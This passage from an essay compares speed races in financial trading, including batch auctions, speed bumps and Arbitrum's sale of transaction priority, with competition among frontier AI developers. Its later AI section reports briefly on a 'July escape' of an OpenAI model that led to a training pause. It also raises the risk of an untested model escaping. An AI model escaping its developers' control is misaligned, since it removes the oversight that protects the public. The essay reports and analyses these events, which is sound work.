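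These auctions first grew for reasons that had little to do with speed. European rules had capped trading in dark pools, and much of the growth came from shares suspended from dark trading under those caps, according to the regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), quoted in Markets Media's *ESMA's Periodic Auction Review Gets Positive Response*. But the auctions have kept growing. ESMA (2026) reports that continuous trading on public exchanges lost market share between 2022 and 2025, partly to batch auctions. Virtu, another large trading firm, reports in its *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) that periodic auctions made up 13% of trading in April 2026, or more than €8 billion a day, compared with 52% for continuous trading.

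Most of these auctions have not worked as Budish and colleagues intended. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, ESMA found in 2019 that traders had tied 99.9% of their orders to a reference price from elsewhere. About 80% of orders traded halfway between the bid and the ask on the continuous market. Such an auction protects its users from some of the speed race, but it takes its price from a market where the race continues.

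The effect on investors is unclear. Zhang and Ibikunle found in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* that as trading moved into periodic auctions, quoting firms lost less to better-informed or faster traders. That supports the theory, but liquidity declined and prices reflected information less well. The limits on dark trading caused some of the damage, but it is hard to say how much. In an earlier version of the study, Ibikunle concluded that the auctions themselves had helped liquidity, though not enough to offset the harm from the limits.

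In the United States, Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold periodic auctions on one of its smaller exchanges. Markets Media's *Cboe Periodic Auctions Go Global* explains that the auctions last a fixed 100 milliseconds and are combined with continuous trading. In data from December 2024 to May 2025, Cboe found that prices during the second after an auction trade were about 1.6 basis points more favourable to the trader than after trades with displayed orders. Less sniping would produce this result, but Cboe is promoting its own product, and patient investors may be more likely to choose auctions.

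### Objections

Batching makes everyone wait, by half the interval between batches on average if orders arrive at random, and an investor in a hurry can't pay to skip the wait. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) presents a model in which batch auctions do worse than continuous trading because of this delay and because some orders go unfilled. In the model, the uncertainty keeps some traders away. In a simulation, 39.9% of potential traders took part in the batch market, compared with 43.6% in the continuous one.

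Traders lose less by waiting when the auctions are closer together, as Aldridge acknowledges. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, an eighth of the time it takes to blink. A pension fund probably loses nothing by waiting that long.

Unfilled orders are a more serious problem, because shortening the time between auctions does not solve it. Citadel Securities adds that sharing out scarce shares in proportion to order size encourages traders to ask for more than they want. They would risk receiving the full amount, but the inflated orders could still distort the auction. How often an ordinary investor would receive fewer shares than they ordered depends on how many shares trading firms offer at the auction price.

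Traders would have good reason to send their orders at the last moment, since a later order can take account of more news. This wouldn't just move the race to the end of each interval, because nobody gains by arriving before a rival who also makes the deadline, and because orders are sealed, waiting doesn't reveal what others have bid. A faster firm would have an advantage only in the final window, which the fraction d/T already counts. Auctions of random length, such as Cboe's in Europe, make the deadline harder to aim for but don't shrink the window, because a faster firm can still react to news that breaks slightly closer to the end, whenever the end comes.

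Batching trades on one exchange may also accomplish little while others trade continuously, because traders who profit from speed and investors who want to trade at once can go elsewhere. According to the European figures, batch auctions can attract plenty of business anyway, but more than half of trading is still continuous, so firms have nearly as much reason to buy speed as before. To end the race in a share, every important exchange that trades it would have to switch to batches, and exchanges have had their own reasons not to.

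The remaining objection, about price discovery, comes from *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, also by Aldridge. It argues that batching replaces one drawback with another, because no new price can form between auctions. It cites a model by Du and Zhu (2017) in which auctions should be much more frequent than news if news comes at unpredictable times. Short intervals easily meet that standard. In the worked example, where news comes once a minute, an exchange with a 100-millisecond interval would hold 600 auctions for each piece of news.

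Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took orders from a continuous market and rematched them in batches one second apart. The trades and prices were nearly the same, which suggests that a one-second interval does little harm to prices, although traders in a real batch market would presumably send different orders. With one-minute intervals, price crashes were much less severe.

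Longer intervals may improve prices by bringing more orders together. *Optimal auction duration* (2019) estimated that, for price quality alone, the best interval for 77 European shares was between one and five minutes. Continuous trading did nearly as well by the same measure.

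## Deliberate delays and the open sale of priority

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to some or all incoming orders. It changes trading much less than batch auctions, which replace continuous trading, because the exchange still handles orders one at a time, only a little later. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, say that so many exchanges prefer speed bumps to larger reforms for this reason, and list six trading venues that had adopted one by mid-2019.

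The effect of a delay depends on whose messages the exchange holds back. Suppose news breaks at time zero. Sniper A's order reaches the exchange after 100 microseconds, sniper B's after 105, and the quoting firm's cancellation after 110. The table shows when the exchange would act on each message under continuous trading and under four designs that change the timing.

| Microseconds after the news | Sniper A | Sniper B | Cancellation | Winner |
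|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 105 | 110 | Sniper A |
| 350 for everyone | 450 | 455 | 460 | Sniper A |
| 1,000 for snipers only | 1,100 | 1,105 | 110 | Quoting firm |
| Random, 1,000 to 3,000 (one possible draw) | 2,000 | 1,305 | 2,710 | Sniper B |
| 200,000 for everyone except B, who bought a head start | 200,100 | 105 | 200,110 | Sniper B |

### The same delay for everyone

If the exchange holds every message for 350 microseconds, A is still 5 microseconds ahead of B and wins, so speed is worth as much as before.

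Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, so Khapko and Zoican tested this in a laboratory with 56 students. In each of 32 rounds, three students raced one another and a computer that was trying to cancel an out-of-date quote. The first student to beat the computer won 100 units of play money, which the experimenters later exchanged for dollars. Before each round, the students could spend part of a small budget on faster orders. Without a speed bump, they spent 75% of it. When the experimenters delayed everyone equally, including the computer, the students spent about the same amount.

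IEX, an American exchange, has the best-known equal delay, which holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. The delay protects some orders, but only because IEX exempts its own price changes from it. Traders can peg an order to prices elsewhere, and IEX then changes the order's price without the delay whenever those prices move.

Suppose the best bid and ask on other exchanges are $10.00 and $10.02, and an investor on IEX has pegged an order to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. Bad news then pushes the other prices down to $9.96 and $9.98. A sniper rushes to sell to the investor at $10.01. The sniper's order reaches IEX after 100 microseconds, but the delay keeps it from trading until 450 microseconds. By then IEX has had time to receive the new prices and lower the investor's bid to $9.97.

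According to *Modeling bid and ask price dynamics with an extended Hawkes process* (2022), IEX also watches for signs that prices on other exchanges are about to worsen, and some pegged orders offer less generous prices while those signs last. The same study found that traders on IEX reacted less strongly to recent price changes than traders on other exchanges. This may be because they relied on the delay for protection, though IEX may also attract slower traders.

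The delay does not protect an order at a fixed price, because the owner's cancellation goes through the same delay as the snipers' orders. Traders still race for those orders, as they do on the other exchanges whose prices IEX copies. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) cites a finding that spreads narrowed by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points around the time IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016. But IEX had been delaying orders since 2013, when it was a private venue, so the narrowing may be due more to its new status than to the delay.

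### A delay for snipers only

A selective speed bump delays orders that would trade immediately but lets cancellations straight through, giving every quoting firm the exemption that IEX gives itself. In the table, the quoting firm cancels at 110 microseconds and the fastest sniper cannot trade until 1,100. The quoting firm could react almost 1,000 microseconds more slowly than its fastest rival and still cancel in time. If all quoting firms can do that, sniping stops, and investors no longer pay for it through wider spreads.

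Some racing continues. Snipers can still compete for the quotes of firms too slow to use the extra time. Quoting firms also race one another to post new prices, because the exchange fills orders at the same price in order of arrival.

In Khapko and Zoican's laboratory experiment, a selective delay reduced spending on speed by only 20%. Lengthening the delay by two seconds, in a game where orders normally took several seconds to arrive, cut spending by about another 8%. The computer canceled its quote at random times and was sometimes slow, so the students always had some chance of winning. Snipers would have less chance against a professional firm that reliably reacts within the delay, so a delay could reduce spending more in real markets.

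Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, introduced a selective delay in June 2019 for options on French and German shares. An option on a share is a right to buy or sell it at a fixed price, so the option's value depends on the share price, and one jump in that price can leave many option quotes out of date. Eurex traded more than 26,000 different options on 80 French companies that year. It made anyone accepting a quote for one of these options wait 3,000 microseconds.

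Le Moign found that quoted spreads on Eurex narrowed by 15.9% after the change. Fast firms appeared to trade less, and total volume fell by 5.1%, as one would expect if some of the missing trades were snipes. But the spread investors paid narrowed by only 0.6%.

Comparisons with Euronext, a rival exchange without a delay, make the benefit harder to judge. For options that traded on both exchanges, quoted spreads narrowed by 8.5% on Eurex and by 7.2% on Euronext. Options that traded only on Eurex attracted fewer fast firms but showed no other significant change. Le Moign suggests that fast firms moved to Euronext and increased competition there, but something unrelated to the delay could also have improved both markets. The evidence that the delay drove fast firms away from Eurex is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saved investors money. Eurex extended the delay to options on a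 major European share index in October 2022, as FX News Group's *Eurex to activate Passive Liquidity Protection in EURO STOXX 50 Index Options* reported.

A selective delay also lets quoting firms avoid trading with investors who have no news. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, adopted one in September 2015. Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares and sees 1,000 on offer at the same price on each of three exchanges, including Alpha. The investor's orders reach all three 100 microseconds after they are sent. The other two exchanges fill their orders immediately, but Alpha holds its order for at least another 1,000 microseconds. A fast quoting firm sees the two trades, guesses that a large buyer is at work, and cancels its offer on Alpha 400 microseconds after the investor sent the orders. That offer was up to date until the investor's own orders revealed the plan to buy more. The investor gets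 2,000 shares and probably has to pay more for the rest.

Traders call this quote fading, and it can hurt other quoting firms. If firms on Alpha avoid large buyers, firms on other exchanges trade with those buyers more often and bear more of the losses when prices move. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that Alpha's delay increased the profits of its fast quoting firms at the expense of quoting firms elsewhere and of the market as a whole. Le Moign reports that the study found spreads widened by 0.6 basis points.

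By contrast, a Canadian regulator's study, which Mondo Visione published in summary, found no material change in trading costs across the market. It also found that average trade size rose by about 5% overall and by about 75% on Alpha. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so neither study could fully isolate the delay's effect.

### Random delays

Alpha originally drew each delay at random from between 1,000 and 3,000 microseconds. If every order gets its own random delay, a small lead is unreliable, because the firm that arrives first may draw a long delay and lose to a rival that arrives later and draws a short one.

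Suppose two snipers race, one has a lead of L, and the longest possible delay exceeds the shortest by D. If all delays in that range are equally likely, the leader wins with probability:

1 − ½ × (1 − L / D)²

With Alpha's range, D is 2,000 microseconds.

| Lead in microseconds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2% |
| 500 | 71.9% |
| 1,000 | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 100% |

Under continuous trading, each of these leads would win every time. With a random delay, a lead of 5 microseconds wins barely more than half the time, so the delay reduces the advantage of small leads much as a batch auction does. But unlike a batch auction, it doesn't make snipers bid against each other, so one of them still gets the shares at the old price and the quoting firm loses as much as before.

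Snipers can also improve their odds by sending multiple copies of an order. The exchange draws a separate random delay for each copy, and a sniper needs only one copy to get through first. If two equally fast firms compete and one sends nine copies while the other sends one, the firm that sends nine wins 90% of the time.

Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, worked out how far this would go. In their model, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies sent. If N firms compete for a prize worth V and each copy costs C, each firm sends:

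(N − 1) / N² × V / C

With five firms, a $10 prize and a cost of 10 cents a copy, each firm sends 16 copies, so together they send 80 and spend $8 to win $10. On a stock exchange, where sending an order and canceling it usually costs nothing, firms would have even less reason to hold back. An exchange could charge for copies, limit them, or give all of a firm's orders the same delay.

Traders already send copies of the same transaction on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers on which people trade cryptocurrencies. Messages reach these ledgers over public networks, which add random delays of their own. On several fast blockchains, trading programs seldom paid extra for priority even where they could, according to *When Priority Fails* (2025). Instead, they sent duplicate transactions, most of which failed.

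Economists disagree about whether random delays reduce spending on speed. In *Liquid speed*, Brolley and Zoican (2019) cite a model in which random delays increase it. A fixed delay can be long enough to protect every quote, so snipers have no reason to be fast, but a random delay occasionally lets a sniper through. Khapko and Zoican expected the same result but found no clear difference between fixed and random delays in a laboratory experiment.

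For investors, the main drawback of a random delay is that they can't plan around it. In July 2023 Alpha replaced its random delay with a fixed one of 1,000 microseconds. An investor's software can now hold back orders for other exchanges by the same amount, so all the orders take effect together and quoting firms get no warning. TSX (2023), which runs Alpha, reports that large institutions then obtained 87% of the shares they tried to trade there, up from 75%, and individual investors 91%, up from 86%. Quoting firms lost slightly more on average after each trade because they had fewer chances to withdraw their quotes in time.

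### Selling the head start

An exchange can create a much larger speed advantage and sell it, instead of trying to cancel out the existing one. Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain faster and more cheaply than Ethereum itself, tried this from April 2025 to September 2026. One computer decides the order of Arbitrum's transactions, much as an exchange's computer does for shares. Trading firms watch prices on large cryptocurrency exchanges and race to exploit out-of-date prices on Arbitrum.

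Under Arbitrum's Timeboost system, firms bid in secret for one minute of priority. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. During that minute, Arbitrum processed the winner's transactions as soon as they arrived and held everyone else's for 200,000 microseconds, a fifth of a second. In the table, B could have arrived nearly that much later than A and still won, so being a few microseconds faster than B didn't help. The losing bidders could still race one another for anything B left behind.

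Selling priority leaves the prize intact but is supposed to change where the money goes. If the head start is worth $30 to each of two firms, both should bid nearly $30, and the winner pays that to the network. Money that firms would have spent on faster equipment instead goes to the network, which can use it for something else.

The early results were encouraging. Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks for two months before and two months after Timeboost began. They counted bursts of identical transactions, a sign of firms sending copies to win races. These became less common on Arbitrum than on the other networks, and Arbitrum's revenue rose. In a simpler comparison of Arbitrum alone, before and after the change, repeated transactions fell by 36% to 44%, depending on which other factors were included.

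In a longer and less favourable study, *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025, since updated with data to April 2026), Messias and Ferreira Torres found that three firms had won 99.74% of the auctions. About 30% of the transactions that used the head start failed. The failure rate across the whole network fell only slightly, from 13.8% to 12.6%. The researchers conclude that Timeboost moved much of the wasteful duplication into the fast lane. In its first year, Timeboost raised 2,443 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $7.1 million, but the price of a head start had collapsed by the end of that year.

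Part of the trouble was that firms had to bid before they knew what would happen in the minute they were bidding on. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) found that bids only weakly predicted how much the head start would earn, though firms were much better at judging longer periods. Winners also left most of their time unused. In an average minute, the winner put a transaction into only about 11% of the blocks, the small groups in which Arbitrum records transactions.

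This created an opening for a reseller called Kairos, which bid for whole minutes and let other firms pay only for the transactions they sent. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that until February 2026 two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, competed with each other and won nearly every auction. On 12 February they largely stopped bidding and began buying access through Kairos, which won 99.6% of the auctions over the next six days at prices close to the minimum.

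Arbitrum responded by making the minimum bid seven and a half times higher. In the following week, only 194 of roughly 10,000 auctions received a bid. Arbitrum then restored the old minimum and bidding resumed, but the winner typically paid 14.8% of its own bid, compared with 62.7% before the firms switched to Kairos. The trading firms' estimated profits, not counting what they paid for access, stayed about the same, so Arbitrum was receiving much less of the head start's value.

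Öz and colleagues do not allege that the firms made an agreement. With only two serious bidders, each gains if neither pushes up the price, and a shared reseller makes it easier for both to hold back. Many of the payments were private, so it is unknown how the firms and Kairos divided the savings.

### A bid for every transaction

Offchain Labs (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a formal proposal to the people who govern Arbitrum, recommended replacing Timeboost. The company, which develops Arbitrum's software, argued that too few firms had taken part and that collusion would be harder if firms had to compete over every transaction. The new system has been running since 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*.

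Arbitrum now collects transactions for 125,000 microseconds and ranks them by the fee each sender offers. In effect, it holds a batch auction for places in the queue. A sniper that arrives 100 microseconds after the news has no advantage over one that arrives at 105, unless the round ends between their arrivals or both offer the same fee. Firms can also decide what to bid after seeing the opportunity. In Brolley and Zoican's model, traders who buy speed only when they need it still race, but for shorter periods, leaving computing power free for other uses the rest of the time.

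Base, another network built on Ethereum, already ranked transactions by fee when it replaced each two-second auction with ten 200-millisecond auctions in July 2025. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) of Offchain Labs estimate that this cut the fees that trading firms offered by 59%, probably because fewer rivals had time to enter each auction. They also found that a firm offering a higher fee sometimes lost to one that arrived earlier, though in no more than 2.7% of contested opportunities by value.

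Speed probably matters more than that figure suggests. Capponi and Zhu point out that firms on fee-ranking networks offer no fee for some kinds of trade. Their transactions tie, so the earliest wins, and the firms go back to sending copies.

### What a rule has to change

As with batch auctions, a firm will buy speed only if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the cost. A rule that doesn't change the cost of speed can weaken the race only by changing who wins or how much the winner keeps. A selective delay changes who wins, because the quoting firm no longer has to be the fastest to withdraw its quote in time. An auction for priority reduces how much the winner keeps, but only while rivals bid against one another, and Arbitrum lost most of that benefit when two firms stopped competing in the bidding. A delay that applies equally to everyone does neither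 by itself, however long, which is a reason to be cautious about mandatory waiting periods for AI models.

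## What a lead is worth in frontier AI, compared with trading

A sniper wins a few cents a share in each race, while an AI developer's prize is what it gains from being ahead of its rivals, apart from the value of its product. The value of that prize depends on how long the lead lasts, whether the customers it attracts stay, and whether being ahead helps the developer get further ahead.

### How long a lead lasts

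The winner of a London trading race is usually 5 to 10 microseconds ahead. Leads in AI last for weeks or months.

The shortest leads are those between the top companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into one score, put Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later. Gemini scored 144.6 and o3 scored 147.1, but the margins of error overlapped, so the change in first place was uncertain. The best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference was roughly two months of progress.

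Developers of open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates vary by skill. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, calculated in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that open models lag by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. It also observes that the gap resets with every round of releases. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

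Leads are short partly because rivals learn from the leader. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but o1's release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

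Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses this rapid catching up to argue against dropping safety rules for national advantage. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its rules for speed would gain only a very temporary lead.

All of these figures compare released models. Developers also have unreleased ones, so the real gaps could be longer or shorter.

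Even a short lead in AI is too long to handle the way an exchange would. Batch auctions held every 100 milliseconds make traders wait up to 10,000 times as long as the typical margin by which one trader beats another, and investors hardly notice the delay. A wait 10,000 times as long as a three-month lead in AI would last 2,500 years.

### Whether customers stay

A developer that is ahead for only three months could still profit for years if the customers it attracted never left. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that the first company to release a model gets a larger share of the market because customers build software around it and find it costly to switch. However, the evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that customers do switch.

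*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August two open-weight models could do many of the coding and other tasks that had lifted Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That was twice what OpenAI's paid service for software developers had handled in March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown since. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60% as much.

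Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful as more people use them. A chatbot works equally well whatever the user's friends use, unlike a telephone, which is useless to someone whose friends are all on a different network. Customers also care about cost, speed and reliability, so a company without the most capable model can still sell a good one, whereas a sniper that comes second in a trading race gets nothing.

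When customers can switch easily, a developer keeps less after losing its lead, but it can earn more while ahead because it attracts customers more quickly. Suppose having the best model brings in an extra $10 million of profit a day. A 90-day lead is then worth $900 million, even if every new customer leaves on day 91. To keep earning that extra profit, the developer has to get ahead again. Trading firms are in much the same position, since the profit from winning one race doesn't carry over to the next.

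Nobody has published a good estimate of the commercial value of a lead in frontier AI. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers will pay a great deal for capable models, but they would have paid some of that money for an equally good model with no lead over its rivals.

### How a lead could grow

A lead could help a developer get further ahead through AI R&D automation, the use of AI models to do the research that produces better models.

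OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements. Until June 2026, its research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Running time is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did, so the company also estimated how often they succeeded.

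| Task, by the time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come from a November update summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that the rise may not be entirely due to better models, because researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

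METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of AI progress. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

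Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its lead rests partly on knowledge that rivals could use.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, less than a year away. But faster research doesn't automatically make a lead last longer. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and each improves its models by one unit a month until they reach a level at which AI doubles that pace. A reaches the level first and gains six units in the three months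 before B gets there. B is then six units behind instead of three, but since both now improve by two units a month, the lead is still three months.

A's lead is still three months, but it is more valuable because A can do more in that time than before. To lengthen it, A would need something B can't get by following the same path, such as extra computing power bought with A's higher revenue. If B could copy A's methods, the lead would shrink.

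The public figures don't yet show leads growing. Raschka's December estimate of the gap, 93 days, is shorter than Mozilla's September estimate of 4.4 months, though the two used different measures. If AI R&D automation were already widening the leaders' advantage over everyone else, open-weight models would probably be falling further behind.

There are also reasons to doubt how far the acceleration will go. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own records with forecasts based on benchmarks, which are standard tests. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmarks imply that agents can handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's records show, and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, agents at OpenAI reach that success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks that would take about 9.

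Critics have replied that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks researchers set may be impossible. Naam's comparison also measures something different from METR's study. Short task lengths make it less likely that agents will soon run the whole process alone, but the pace could still double, because a researcher who directs many agents on short tasks could work much faster.

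In six months of OpenAI's own data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects that the work hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Computing power may also hold progress back. Arbel and Tokson expect the final limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where the leader in software may have no advantage. By their account, China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has.

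### What the public gains and risks

Earlier progress in AI, unlike slightly faster share prices, could help many people, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI. OpenAI has published cases in which GPT-5, a model it has since replaced, helped scientists find new results. It says that it selected these cases as illustrations and that the work needed expert oversight. An OpenAI vice-president said in a January report (OpenAI, 2026) that science was entering "a new acceleration phase".

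Suppose a new model lets scientists find a drug that will save 100,000 lives a year, and a rival would have released an equally good model three months later. The first developer's lead then saves up to 25,000 lives. The benefit would be smaller if laboratories already had more promising drugs than they could test.

However, the developer's prize can be much larger than its contribution. If it beats its rival by a single day, it may still attract most of the new customers, but patients get the drug only one day sooner. Hirshleifer's distinction between the private and social value of information applies here too. A rule that removed the reward for being a day ahead would do patients very little harm. A rule that delayed both developers by three months would cause up to 25,000 deaths in this example, so it would be justified only if the extra time prevented something at least as bad.

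Developers also argue that faster AI development makes AI safer. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous systems. From January to September 2026, its tally of safety and alignment work rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the July escape. It also said it could not assume that safety research would keep up with the models.

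The harms of racing differ even more than the benefits. Like trading firms, rival AI developers may waste money, in their case by duplicating one another's research. The greater worry is the hazard externality, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others. If a company skips a month of testing and its model escapes, people who never bought the model can suffer.

Most of that danger lies in the future. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

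Removing the reward for being first would end nearly all the waste of a trading race, but an AI developer with no rivals could still build something dangerous.

### Evidence that rivalry changes conduct

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI. In December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" because Gemini had passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Qi recounts that OpenAI moved resources from planned products into competing with Google. The episode shows how quickly a rival's lead can change a company's plans, though it doesn't show that OpenAI did less safety work as a result.

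In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments. It dropped a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival companies carried on.

Qi regards both episodes as the predictable result of a race. Kaplan's explanation shows that rivals' behaviour mattered, but his reason differs somewhat from that of trading firms. A trading firm keeps buying speed because it would lose money by stopping. Kaplan argued that stopping would do no good, which could be true even if Anthropic lost nothing by stopping. A smaller prize would weaken the trading firm's reason, while addressing Kaplan's would take a limit that binds every competitor at once.

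Companies do sometimes slow down without one, as Anthropic did with its recent six-week delay. After the July escape, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But slowing one model doesn't leave a company's computers idle. In August OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and over the next week the computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. A partial pause may therefore set a developer back less than it appears to.

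Episodes like these can't show what the companies would have done without rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han tried to study this question under controlled conditions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis.

Each participant played a company in a race against one rival. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

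| Choices in a round | Units for each player |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for Safe, 2.4 for Unsafe |
| Both Unsafe | 2 each |

The winner could also lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would tie and receive 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize with a tiny lead, as in trading. Even in the group with the highest risk, the player would have only a 10% chance of losing everything and could expect about 99 units.

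Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A separate test of people's appetite for gambling also did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

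The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed, so they are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest is that players responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, where the usual limit is 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis of all rounds together, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

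Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether rivalry itself made people less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt everybody. The experiment does give some reason to think that one competitor's haste encourages another's, as Kaplan's explanation also implies.

### Whether AI is really a race

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can hurry without being in a race. For example, chess champions might play one another fiercely at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. They would be playing chess, but not in a chess tournament, and their strategy would be a mistake. Grace compares AI developers to rival cities, each rushing to be the first to haul a wooden horse through its gates without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemy soldiers.

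The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify putting other people at risk, and because anyone who believes rivals are bound to race will see little point in negotiating with them. Both arguments hold only if going fast is actually in each competitor's interest.

Arbel and Tokson, who write mainly about the United States and China, add that talk of a race can create one. When one country speeds up its AI development, the other sees a threat and does the same, which seems to justify the first country's hurry. They also object that AI has no finish line, so neither country can win permanently.

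Trading, like AI development, has no finish line, but firms still race because a new chance to profit appears every minute. AI developers also earn money from each temporary lead, long before any of them builds a system so dangerous that being first would be worthless. If somebody builds such a system, it will also harm the companies that held back. A company that believes the whole industry is moving too fast can therefore still be worse off if it slows down alone.

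Grace's argument is more persuasive about that last, most dangerous step. A developer that expected to lose control of its next system would have no selfish reason to build it first. The remedy would be to convince the developer of the danger, and no rule about prizes would be needed.

But many developers already say they are convinced. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. At the same time, the company published an account of how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A company might act this way because it saw the danger but expected to lose by slowing down alone, or because it found calling for restraint easier than practising it.

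The table sets out how far the two races match.

| Feature | Trading | Frontier AI | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
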